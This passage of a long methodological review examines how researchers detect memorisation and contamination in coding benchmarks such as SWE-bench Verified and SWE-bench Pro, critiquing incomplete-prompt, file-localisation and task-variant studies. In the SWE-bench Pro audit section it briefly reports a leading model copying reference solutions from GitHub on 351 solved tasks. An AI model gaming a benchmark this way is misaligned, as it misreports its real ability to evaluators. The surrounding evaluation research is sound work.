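In the third task, the models saw only the code that comes before a repair, with no issue description or other hint that anything was wrong. Liang and colleagues counted a task as memorised if the model reproduced at least one block of the gold patch exactly. Claude 4 Opus did so for 31.6% of the Verified tasks, Claude 4 Sonnet for 21.4% and o3-mini for 11.7%.

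This looks like the most direct evidence of verbatim recall in the study, but Liang and colleagues report it only for Verified, so there is no guess rate to compare it with. Some blocks are also very short. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gold patch for the astronomy library Astropy that just replaces `1` with `right` at the end of a line. A few lines earlier, the same function deals with the left-hand side and ends the corresponding line with `left`, so a model that had read that far could easily write `right` without having seen the repair. Patches with several blocks also give the model several chances to match one.

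A test on newer repairs would help, and so would knowing how often the models continued with the faulty code. That code was also public, sometimes for years, so general familiarity with the project could not easily explain a strong preference for the repaired version.

### When the repository already contains the repair

Knowledge of a repository and recall of a repair overlap more than Liang and colleagues' two categories suggest. An accepted patch becomes part of the project's code, so a model can learn the repaired function from a later copy of the repository without seeing the issue. Wu, He and colleagues found 78.9% of the Verified gold patches in The Stack v2, a public collection of training code that ends in September 2023.

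They also devised a kind of incomplete-prompt test to check whether a closed model has trained on a repository. They find code that recurs in the repository, cut it off just before a rare word that the context does not reveal, and check whether the model supplies the word. They then compare its success rate with its rate on repositories from after its training cutoff, which serves as the guess rate. By this measure, every closed model they analysed had trained on all 12 Verified repositories. In a second step, they compare the gold patch with the repository's code at the model's cutoff date to see whether the repair was still there.

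They could then recalculate leaderboard scores using only tasks whose repairs were no longer in the code. These scores are for ordinary attempts, with the repository available. The top ten entries scored lower on the remaining tasks, by 5 to 12% of their original scores. For example, the entry that had solved 78.8% of all the tasks solved 74.7% of the remaining ones.

Part of this fall is due to the remaining tasks being harder, not to memory. By the benchmark's estimates, 9% of all Verified tasks would take a developer more than an hour, compared with about 15% of the remaining tasks. Each entry's overall score would therefore have fallen even if its success rate at every level of difficulty had stayed the same. Allowing for this reduces the drops to between about 2 and 8%. Wu, He and colleagues also report drops of more than 20% on tasks that take one to four hours, but at most 25 such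 tasks remained for each entry.

A model may be able to name the faulty file from memory but gain little from this once it can search the code itself. The remaining tasks are also an imperfect control, since a model could have learned a repair from an older copy of the repository.

### Adding a list of files

In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which files needed changing to fix an issue. They first gave the models only the issue, then the issue and the paths of all the files in the repository. The models never saw the contents of the files.

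Prathifkumar and colleagues compared SWE-bench Verified with two other sources. They took 100 issues from each of five popular Python projects in BeetleBox, an older collection of bugs: Ansible, Airflow, PostHog, LocalStack and LangChain. They also took 109 issues from January 2025 and 50 from September 2025 from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that adds new tasks regularly. Both dates are later than Claude 3.7's training cutoff, which they give as November 2024, so the SWE-rebench issues are a cleaner control for time than Liang and colleagues' newer ones.

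| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Issue only: all files | Issue only: at least one | With file list: all files | With file list: at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.2% | 71.0% | 73.0% | 82.4% |
| BeetleBox | 12.0% | 44.6% | 17.6% | 59.8% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 19.3% | 38.5% | 44.0% | 81.7% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 8.0% | 30.0% | 22.0% | 70.0% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasise the first column and say that the models were six times better on Verified than on BeetleBox at finding the edited files. The ratio calculated from their tables is 5.3, but only 1.6 for finding at least one.

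The difference between the two measures probably reflects the size of the repairs more than memory. If a repair changes a single file, finding one file means finding them all. When Claude 3.7 found at least one file, it found every file in 89% of cases on Verified and 27% on BeetleBox. Both percentages barely change when the model gets the list of files, although the list should make memory much less important. The BeetleBox repairs evidently involve more files, but Prathifkumar and colleagues don't report how many.

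"At least one file" is a fairer measure, and if anything it favours the comparison sets, because a larger repair gives the model more files it could correctly name. With only the issue, Claude 3.7 still scored 32 points higher on Verified than on the January issues. With the list of files, the difference was less than one point, and Claude 3.5 did better on the January issues, at 87.2% against 83.6%. The January issues therefore can't have been much harder to match to a file, and the models did worse on them without the list because they didn't know which files existed.

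Prathifkumar and colleagues reject this explanation, arguing that models that had learned the layout of popular projects should also know the layout of those in BeetleBox. But popular projects aren't equally familiar. Django has been public since 2005 and LangChain only since 2022, so people have had much more time to copy and discuss Django's code. SWE-rebench also draws on different repositories from SWE-bench, so its results can't separate the effect of a new issue from the effect of an unfamiliar project.

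Liang and colleagues compared older and newer issues from the same repositories, but couldn't be sure that the models hadn't seen the newer ones. Prathifkumar and colleagues used later issues, but from different repositories. A better test would use issues in the SWE-bench repositories from before and after a model's training cutoff, and supply a list of files with each issue. If the model still did much better on the older issues, its knowledge of the repositories' layout couldn't explain the difference.

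### Revealing an issue piece by piece

In the tests above, a model sees the whole issue at once, and a detailed issue can lead a good programmer to the right file. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), human experts divided each Verified issue into pieces, from the most general to the most specific. The model first saw only the task's ID and a few of the pieces, with no code, gold patch or tests. The experts then revealed more of the issue in rounds. After each round, they checked the model's answer against the hidden material for correct details that the prompt had not yet given. When they saw signs of recall, they could stop revealing pieces and ask for something more concrete.

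They sorted the results into four categories:

| Category | What the model supplied |
|---|---|
| No valid recall | Nothing specific to the task |
| File or symbol recall | The affected files, or names from the code |
| Repair-logic recall | The main idea of the repair |
| Patch or test recall | Actual lines of the patch, or details of the tests |

Every model showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled part of the patch or tests on more than 18%. (Chen, Yang and colleagues use this as the opening experiment for a larger study, in which they disguise the repositories themselves.)

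The 18% is much stronger evidence than the 65%. The larger figure includes tasks where the model named only a file or function, which someone who knows the library might do from a general description of the bug. It also includes tasks where the model worked out the idea of the repair, which a good programmer can often do from a clear issue. Details of hidden tests are much harder to infer, especially arbitrary ones such as a test's name or the values it uses. Lines from a patch vary more in how hard they are to infer, and some, like the one-word change in Astropy, are easy to predict.

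A correct detail also counts for more the earlier the model supplies it. A correct file name is much more impressive after one vague phrase than after nearly the whole issue. Chen, Yang and colleagues give only totals, so readers can't tell how many successes came early. The experts' follow-up requests also gave the models extra chances to say something correct.

The task ID can trigger a memory while revealing almost nothing about the bug. For example, `django__django-11999` contains only a project name and a pull request number. If a model can describe the repair from that and a few general words, it has very probably seen the task before. But every case included the ID, so the results don't show how much it contributed. Repeating some of the tasks with the ID of a different issue from the same project could help show this. A model working from the text should give much the same answer,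 while one relying on the ID might describe the wrong bug.

The experiment also has no fresh issues as a control. Elsewhere in the paper, Chen, Yang and colleagues used 110 SWE-rebench tasks from after GPT-5.4-mini's release, which would have been suitable. Running these through the same rounds, without telling the experts which tasks were new, would have given a guess rate for each of the four categories.

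## Benchmark tasks whose descriptions were incomplete by accident

Some SWE-bench tasks have accidentally incomplete prompts. Their hidden tests check a detail, such as the name of a new function, that the issue doesn't mention. This happens because the developers wrote the tests to confirm their own repair, often after a discussion that the model isn't shown. A model that passes such a task has guessed the missing detail, worked it out from the repository or memorised it.

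OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes a task from the original benchmark whose test checks the exact wording of a warning. The developers settled the wording while discussing the fix, so a model has almost no chance of matching it by reasoning. OpenAI's reviewers were supposed to exclude such tasks from the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, but they missed many.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

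In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a review of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problems they found. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the 138 tasks to be flawed.

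| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation detail that the description omits | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check extra functions that the description omits | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

One task in the first group comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of a codebase, and a user complained that it ignored type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. For a variable `a` marked as text, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. The developers' fix happened to include a new function, `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name. If a patch produces the right diagram but uses a different function name, the test file crashes at the import and none of its tests run.

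A programmer could guess the name from `get_visibility`, a function in the same module, but could just as reasonably choose `get_type_hint` or extend an existing function instead.

One task in the second group comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. SymPy's developers fixed three problems with one function in a single pull request. The task description covers only one of them, a missing root, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

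The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, where flaws are most likely. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, still above the 5 to 10% error rate that Epoch AI estimated earlier in *SWE-bench Verified*. Some of the 362 tasks outside this group probably have flaws too. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two AI models compare the description of every Verified task with its tests. Both models judged the tests too specific in 117 tasks (23%). On tasks already known to be sound or overspecified, the pair flagged 89% of the overspecified ones and 4% of the sound ones.

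The 30 best entries on the public leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged Verified tasks and 88% of the others. The 31% is not a rate of recall, because models often make the same choices as the developers and can easily supply some missing details. Nearly all the top entries passed the few sound tasks that the pair had wrongly flagged, even though the tests for those tasks required details such as a particular list order.

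### Thirty-one tasks and one parameter

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. OpenAI treats this as a sign of contamination, but it doesn't report how many tasks it judged this way or how many attempts GPT-5.2 made. With enough attempts, GPT-5.2 could have solved some of these tasks by guessing, even if each guess was unlikely to be right.

"Almost impossible" may also have been too strong. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the top score on Verified had reached 97% by September 2026. That leaves 15 failures, so the leading model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed tasks. It could have memorised the solutions, but it could also have been better at predicting which names and conventions a project's developers would choose.

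OpenAI's most specific evidence comes from a Django task about formsets, which put several forms on one web page, often to let people edit existing database records. Developers wanted a way to stop people from adding new records at the same time, so the fix added an option called `edit_only`. The hidden tests use that name. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the phrase "`edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" (Django versions) and a note that the code it was working on might be older.

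The name `edit_only` alone would be fairly weak evidence of memorisation. In the request behind the task, *Provide a way for model formsets to disallow new object creation*, Graham complained that formsets had no way to create an "edit only" view. But not everyone who worked on the request chose `edit_only` as the name. Rav (2016), in a message of the same title, proposed `can_create`. Parth Patil, whose work the final repair built on, described an `edit_only` option in *GSoC Task 6* (2019). Django's record of the request shows that after the repair was finished, another developer suggested `can_add`, which would have matched Django's other options. A model could plausibly guess `edit_only`, but it could also have picked one of the other names.

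The remark about versions makes it much less likely that GPT-5.2 guessed the name, because a model that had invented it would have no basis for saying that a later release of Django contained it. The model evidently had some knowledge of that release, though not necessarily from SWE-bench. Django (2022) announced the `edit_only` option in its public release notes for version 4.1, and OpenAI attributes the remark to knowledge of those notes. A programmer who had used version 4.1 would also know the name without having seen the issue or the gold patch.

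Knowing the option's name in advance is still an unfair advantage, because the task is set before the option existed and a maintainer at that time could not have looked the name up. But the model also had to write the code that implements the option, so its success could reflect both memory of the name and real problem-solving.

The exact wording of a message would be harder to guess than an option's name. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes another Django task in SWE-bench, in which the model must mark a feature called `length_is` as due for removal. The tests check the full text of the resulting warning, which the description omits. Few programmers would write the same sentence by chance, and a release note that only named the change would not contain it. A model could still have learned the sentence from a later copy of Django's code.

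### Asking for a repair by its task number

OpenAI then looked for recall directly by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every Verified task. GPT-5 had each task's number, description, gold patch and tests, and up to 15 turns to draw out details. It could change its approach after each reply and write the first words of the other model's answer.

After each turn, a judge model rated how much new, task-specific information the reply contained. Because GPT-5 had the answers, its questions could reveal them, so a second judge checked the strongest cases for leaks. People then reviewed the transcripts OpenAI published, one for each model.

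| Model | Information in the prompt | What the model supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Chat | Task number and part of the issue's title: no database query "when username is None" | The class and method, and the new condition, which also covers a missing password |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Task number and a short description of the change to Astropy | The file and function, a comment word for word, and the lines of code below it |
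| Gemini 3 Flash | Task number only | Both affected classes, the old and new username patterns, and the line numbers |

The Gemini result is very hard to explain unless the model had memorised the repair. The task number, `django__django-11099`, does not indicate that the bug concerns usernames. The gold patch replaces `$` with `\Z` at the end of two patterns, because `$` also accepts a username followed by a line break. Gemini produced both changes exactly. It might have learned them from GitHub or from a copy of the benchmark, but in either case its training data contained the solution to a benchmark task.

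OpenAI also credits GPT-5.2 with the exact gold patch, but the model put the new condition in the wrong place. Django's login code first looks for a username under its usual name, then under whatever name the website uses, such as "email". The gold patch checks for a missing username after both steps. GPT-5.2's version checks before the second step, so it would reject every login on a website that relies on that step. The condition itself matches word for word, but most of it follows from the hint. Only the part about the password, and perhaps the method's name, would be hard for an experienced Django user to supply.

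In the Claude example, the model recited verbatim a comment and code that the gold patch deletes, rather than the repair itself. Those lines were in Astropy's public code before the repair, and any model that attempts the task receives them with the repository. Claude could already tell from the prompt that the repair stopped a certain automatic conversion. It had clearly memorised part of Astropy, but reciting those lines would give it little or no advantage on the task.

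A single example can prove that a model has memorised a particular text if the text is too long or odd to guess, but it can't show how often this happens. With 500 tasks, three models and up to 15 turns each, GPT-5 had as many as 22,500 chances to get a striking reply, and OpenAI chose which ones to publish. This hardly matters for the Gemini transcript, because no realistic number of guesses would produce the right patterns and line numbers from a task number. It matters more for the GPT-5.2 transcript, where a good programmer might come close at the first attempt.

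OpenAI could have reported a rate, because its judge rated every task for every model. It could also have checked whether the models passed flawed tasks more often when the probe had found strong recall. That would have been a better test of its claim that models do better on tasks they saw in training. The published claim rests mainly on the 31 tasks and the `edit_only` remark.

According to a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic has used a Claude model to give each patch a probability of memorisation between 0 and 1, from which a memorisation rate can be calculated. The model checks for copied code and distinctive comments, and discounts any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway. Running it on fresh problems would show how often it wrongly identifies patches as memorised.

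### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended replacing Verified with SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of longer tasks. OpenAI's probe had found fewer and milder cases of recall on Pro, and no model had produced a complete gold patch. The recommendation lasted five months, until July 2026, when OpenAI published an audit of Pro too. By then, scores on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

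An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents investigated each task in its repository and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the second, five engineers reviewed each task separately, which identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* puts the share at about 30% and withdraws the recommendation.

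Some of these tasks have misleading descriptions rather than incomplete ones, and others have tests that check too little, which makes them easier to pass. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in this last group, and the engineers put 9.4% there. The rest of these tasks make up about 23 to 25% of the benchmark. If models always failed them, no score could exceed 77%, so the model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of them.

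A model that passes a task with an incomplete description may have copied the solution rather than remembered it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which presents a repaired version of the benchmark, reports that one leading model had copied the reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks. Without them, outsiders can't easily compare a model's results on flawed and sound tasks.

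### The dilemma for benchmark makers

An omitted detail lowers the scores of models that work from the description, which gives an advantage to models that have seen the answer. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks depend on an omitted detail that nobody could guess. A model that solves 90% of the other 80 tasks and none of these 20 scores 72. A weaker model that solves only 80% of the other 80, but has memorised enough to pass half of these 20, scores 74 and ranks higher.

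Benchmark makers can loosen the tests, add the missing detail to the description or drop the task. Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 remove the unstated requirements from the flagged tests, then regraded 2,186 rejected patches, and 61% passed. Some of these patches were probably wrong. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the rejected patches for those tasks also passed. One loosened test would have accepted a file path that nothing in the issue justified.

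Adding the missing detail to a task description keeps the tests strict, but it can give away the solution. SWE-bench Pro did this from the start by adding a list of requirements to each issue. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 of its tasks, found that these lists often described far more of the gold patch than the tests needed. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports 588 attempts to add only the missing requirements to another set of repair tasks. Just 184 passed the paper's checks, which included a search for leaked solutions.

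When Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-bench Pro, they required each description to state any behaviour of the reference solution that the tests check, but not how the solution achieves it. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the solution then wrote a program from the new description, and the researchers kept the change only if the program passed the tests. They repaired 119 tasks with unstated requirements and dropped another 22, including those where adding the missing detail would have revealed the solution.

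One repaired task concerns a security scanner that lists the applications on a Mac. When the scanner couldn't read an application's name, the original description required it to use the folder's name, which was `Sample.app` in the test, but the hidden test expected `Sample`. No system had passed before the description mentioned removing `.app`, and all five that the researchers tested passed afterwards.

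The earlier failures are informative because the gold patch was public before developers released these models. Even if a model had seen the patch in training, it didn't recall the missing step. The same may be true of other repaired tasks, since every system had failed 18 of 27 of them before the researchers corrected the descriptions. But the researchers found many flaws by examining failed attempts, so these tasks can't show how often models fail to recall a detail.

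Writing new tasks doesn't guarantee complete descriptions either. The DeepSWE benchmark has 113 newly written and reviewed tasks, yet *TestJack* (2026) found unstated requirements in 29 of them. Most models that missed a requirement could still pass the official tests, so the omissions did less harm to their scores.

Flawed tasks are still useful for studying memorisation, as long as they don't count towards a general score. Aggarwal and Hu propose asking models for the missing details with only the issue, then again with the repository, and comparing models with different release dates. If a model can name `get_annotation` only when it sees the repository, it has probably inferred the name from the surrounding code. Comparing release dates is less reliable because newer models may be better at guessing. To check this, researchers could measure how often each model guesses correctly on equally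 incomplete tasks from after its training cutoff.

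## Adding versions in which the task is changed

Incomplete prompts test whether a model can supply missing information, but not whether it follows the information it is given. Suppose two models both solve The Last Big Night, the invented problem about ships, from a prompt that omits the input order. One may understand the problem well enough to solve any variant of it, while the other can only reproduce the published program. To tell them apart, the tester needs a complete prompt that changes the task.

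### Two kinds of change

A tester can change what the problem asks, for example by defining a "big" night as one when more ships passed than on any single earlier night, instead of on all earlier nights combined. Alternatively, the tester can keep the calculation and change how the problem is presented, for example by replacing the lighthouse keeper with a baker who counts loaves and renaming the function.

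| | Changed task | Changed appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Published program | Wrong | Still correct |
| Model that recalls | Returns the published program and fails | May not recognise the problem, so does worse |
| Model that solves | Does about as well as before | Does about as well as before |

A pass is better evidence of problem-solving when the task has been changed. A model that recognises a disguised task can pass by recalling the published program, but that program would not solve a different task.

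The hidden tests have to detect whether a program follows the old rule or the new one, though. Both examples in The Last Big Night have the same answer under either rule. The answers differ for counts of 5, 2 and 6, listed from the earliest night. Night 3 beats each earlier night but not their total of 7, so the answer is 3 under the new rule and NONE under the old one. The tester should therefore write new tests and check that the published program fails at least one.

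Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, applied this idea to 11 kinds of task. For programming, they invented a language called ThonPy, identical to Python except that list positions count from 1. The four models they tested, including GPT-4, generally did much worse on the changed tasks, though usually better than chance.

### Four possible results

Suppose a tester chooses 100 published problems that a model solves with the full prompt, then gives it an incomplete prompt and a changed task for each. These results are invented:

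| | Passes the changed task | Fails the changed task |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the incomplete prompt | 30 | 25 |
| Fails the incomplete prompt | 35 | 10 |

The 25 problems where the model supplies the missing information but fails the changed task are the best candidates for memorisation. The case is stronger if the failed program solves the original problem. On the 35 problems where the model fails without the information but solves the changed task, it seems to be working from the prompt. The 10 problems where it fails both tests are hard to interpret, because the model may depend on the exact original wording or both altered prompts may be faulty. A person should read those prompts.

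The model probably used both memory and reasoning in the 30 double passes, so neither "memorisation" nor "reasoning" alone describes them well. A programmer who has solved Two Sum many times would recognise it from half a sentence and could also write a version for three numbers. Wu and colleagues also say that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

A tester who used only incomplete prompts would see 55 passes and might conclude that the model had merely memorised more than half the problems, although it could also solve variants of 30 of them. Some of the 55 passes may be guesses. If the guess rate is 10%, the earlier formula gives a recall rate of 50%, so about five passes would be guesses, but the table doesn't show which ones.

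In the table, the model solves 30 of the 55 changed tasks (55%) where it passed the incomplete prompt, and 35 of the 45 (78%) where it failed. If the two groups of problems are otherwise similar, this gap suggests that knowing the old solution makes it harder to write a new one.

### Changing what the task asks

Codex solved only 3 of 20 changed HackerRank problems, but nobody counted how many of the failed programs solved the original problems. Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Success is in the Details*, ran a larger and more careful test with 186 variants of easy LiveCodeBench problems. Language models proposed small changes to the wording. In one problem, replacing "add one" with "double one" meant it no longer mattered which number the program changed. Experienced contest programmers then rejected unsolvable variants, judged whether the difficulty had changed, and wrote new solutions.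 The researchers ran these solutions on the old test inputs to get the new expected outputs.

Most models did worse on the variants, often by more than 15%, and their most common error was to solve the original problem. A model that had not been trained on the original would be unlikely to make this error, unless the original was the more conventional task, such as computing a sum rather than a product. Scores fell less for models that reason at length before answering, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the variants than on the originals.

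Long reasoning doesn't always prevent the error. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) found that a reasoning model given a puzzle about "permanently infertile" rabbits changed the phrase to "temporarily infertile", which turned the puzzle back into the famous one behind the Fibonacci numbers.

A model can also reuse a known method without reproducing a memorised program. *UniCode* (2025) reports that models often kept the approach that suited the original problem after a change had made it invalid or too slow. Because this may not be verbatim recall, the tester should compare the programs as well as their results.

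*Break-the-Chain* (Roh, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) used 100 LeetCode problems from LiveCodeBench and, in one condition, had a language model reverse the objective. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 95% to 42.6%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 90% to 15%. But many of the tests still checked for the original answers, so the scores can't measure how well the models adapted. For example, on a problem about counting passengers over 60, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini models followed the reversed instruction and failed, while Qwen2.5-Coder solved the original problem and passed. The word-swap results on LeetCode have the same weakness.

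### Changing only the wording

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems* (IJCNLP, 2025), Jo, Engelmann and Choi tested much smaller changes. They took 750 LeetCode questions that GPT-4o had solved and used the model to replace one, two or three keywords in each with synonyms.

| Keywords replaced | Questions solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 750 | 100%, by selection |
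| One | 694 | 93% |
| Two | 682 | 90.9% |
| Three | 680 | 90.7% |

The researchers take the drop as evidence that GPT-4o relies on memorised wording instead of reasoning. However, they started with only the questions it had already solved, and they report no second run with the original wording. GPT-4o would probably have failed some of the 750 on another attempt even if the wording had stayed the same. It might also have passed some of the 441 questions it had failed if they had been reworded, but the researchers left those out.

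The size of each drop fits this explanation. The first synonym reduced the number of passes by 56, the second by another 12 and the third by only 2 more. If the exact wording had been triggering memorised solutions, the later changes would probably have caused larger drops.

A small drop in score when a problem is changed doesn't show that a model hasn't memorised it. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained ten models on questions from five benchmarks, none of them about code, and tested 20 ways of altering the questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, lighter training on the original questions changed whether a model answered correctly in 11.8% of cases. When the questions were reworded with synonyms, the figure was 11.2%, so the new wording removed almost none of the effect of having seen the questions.

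Related questions that required more analysis reduced the figure to 3.0%, but they were also a different test, because even before the extra training, models got a different result on a third of them, compared with 6.5% of the questions with synonyms. Testers therefore have to choose between light changes that leave the effect of memorisation largely intact and heavier ones that may alter the difficulty.

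Roh and colleagues tried heavier rewrites, including one that turned each problem into a story. Their headline figures suggest that the stories raised the scores of eight of nine models, by up to 25.7 percentage points, and lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 90% to 63.35%. But with one program for each of 100 problems, every score should be a whole percentage, which 63.35% is not.

The paper's breakdown by difficulty gives different results. In it, Claude solved 41 of the problems rewritten as stories, and seven of the nine models did worse on the stories than on the originals. Every model except Claude scored between 7 points below and 3 points above its original score. The largest gain in the paper's abstract, 35.3 points for Llama 3.1 with altered examples, is only 12 points in the breakdown. Claude lost at least 49 points under all five kinds of rewrite in the breakdown, so its drop on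 the stories may have little to do with the story format.

Some of the rewrites also changed the task by accident. Claude, as a judge, gave the stories 8.89 out of 10 for preserving the original logic, but gave the prompts with supposedly irrelevant extra constraints 3.82. A model may therefore fail one of those prompts because it followed the added constraints.

### Disguising a whole repository

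A repository has many more familiar features to disguise than a short problem. Chen and colleagues, whose experts revealed SWE-bench issues piece by piece, also tested agents on disguised versions of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. They made four changes:

- **Reworded issues:** A language model rewrote the issue, and another checked that no essential information was missing.
- **Renamed code:** The agent saw new names for the project's files, classes and functions. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`.
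- **Reordered files:** Functions and classes appeared in a different order.
- **Rewritten functions:** The code near the repair looked different but behaved the same.

To save money, they reordered and rewrote only code related to the gold patch. They kept a version only if the existing features still passed their tests and the bug was still there.

| Share of tasks solved | Original | Reworded | Renamed | Reordered | Rewritten | All four |
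|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | – | – | – | 42.3% |

All four changes together lowered success by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Gemini had the largest drop, but the researchers ran it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming lowered success the most, and rewording had almost no effect. The agents also took 62 to 116% more actions. For the two models that the researchers analysed in detail, over 80% of the extra actions involved exploring the code. In one Django task, an agent submitted the same repair both times, but took 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the changed one.

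These drops alone would be weak evidence of memorisation, because a name like `LedgerSuite` would mislead even a programmer who had never seen Django.

Chen and colleagues therefore disguised 110 SWE-rebench tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. If the disguise made repositories harder to repair in general, success should have fallen on these tasks too. The model solved 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise. It still took more actions on the disguised tasks, but only 8% more, compared with 76% more on Verified.

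The unchanged success rate on SWE-rebench is limited evidence, because 17.27% is only 19 tasks. On Verified, GPT-5.4-mini solved about a quarter fewer tasks when they were disguised. The same proportional drop on SWE-rebench would be four or five tasks, which chance variation could mask. The difference in actions is stronger evidence, though SWE-rebench uses other repositories, which may be easier to explore. The other three models also need a control.

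Even with a perfect control, the drop could reflect knowledge of the repositories rather than memory of particular repairs.

Le and colleagues tested more directly whether names trigger recall. They gave models familiar programs with new inputs and counted how often the models predicted the old output from the dataset. The models did this much less often, and in many cases never, after the names were disguised. An old answer to a new input is better evidence of memory than a drop in accuracy, because confusion alone would seldom produce the old answer.

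### When the changed version is harder or less clear

Some changes make a task harder even though they preserve the program's behaviour. In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered SWE-bench Verified repositories so that agents had to search more. They routed imports through four extra files, placed misleading near-copies beside the file that needed repair, and moved fixed values into separate files. Average success across eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%. This drop is bigger than any in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but it isn't evidence of memorisation, because agents would have to do the extra searching in an unfamiliar repository too.

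*Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (2025) provides some of the best checks on the difficulty of changed tasks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues changed one piece of logic in each of 378 MBPP problems and 1,140 problems from BigCodeBench, a newer and harder set. Four programmers, who didn't know how the models had done, judged 91% of the MBPP pairs and 79% of the BigCodeBench pairs to be similar in difficulty. The rest were split almost evenly between harder and easier.

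The researchers also had the same language model reword the original problems without changing their meaning. If the language model's writing style were causing the failures, scores on these versions should have dropped too.

| Average loss, relative to the original score | MBPP | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded, same task | 0% | 5.4% |
| Changed task | 11.8% | 45.9% |

Difficulty and unfamiliar wording therefore seem to explain only a small part of the loss. Memorisation of particular problems doesn't necessarily explain the rest, because the loss was much larger on BigCodeBench than on MBPP, even though MBPP is older and models have had more time to encounter it.

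In a further experiment, the researchers multiplied the relative loss by the similarity between the models' programs and the original solutions, so the score is high when a model fails but its program stays close to the original. Training Llama-3.1-8B on some BigCodeBench problems raised this score from 0.07 to 0.18 on others that were not used in the training. A model can evidently keep producing a familiar kind of solution without having memorised the particular one.

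Testers can check whether a change is clear to the model by asking a much easier question about it. Wu and colleagues did this for ThonPy by asking about simple operations such as picking an item from a list. For the changed version of The Last Big Night, the tester could ask whether night 3 is big when the counts, starting with the earliest night, are 5, 2 and 6. A model that answers no has not understood the new rule, so its failure on the full task is little evidence of whether it can write the program.

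When only the task's appearance changes, the published solution can also be used to check the new version. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) requires that solution to remain correct without modification, and forbids rewrites that add difficulty through vague wording or missing information.

The failed programs are also worth running on the original problem's tests. A harder or vaguer task should lead to many kinds of wrong program, but seldom to a correct solution to the original problem, which the prompt no longer describes. Making the same kind of change to fresh problems, which have no published solutions for the model to recall, would show how often it solves the original version simply because that version is more conventional.

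## What a success shows

Suppose that The Last Big Night, the invented problem about ships, had been public for years. A tester deletes the order of the counts and both examples, but a model still writes a program that reads the latest night first and passes the hidden tests. It is tempting to conclude that the model has memorised the problem, and that its score on the full prompt is therefore worth little. With D for the missing detail, the argument is:

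1. The prompt lacks D.
2. The program contains D.
3. Nothing that remains in the prompt implies D.
4. The model did not hit on D by luck.
5. So D came from training on this problem.
6. So the model's score on the full prompt reflects recall.

Careful design can make the four premises fairly secure. The conclusion about training is less certain, because a model can learn D from other sources. The conclusion about the score does not follow, because a model may remember a problem and also be able to solve it.

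### Does the program really contain the detail?

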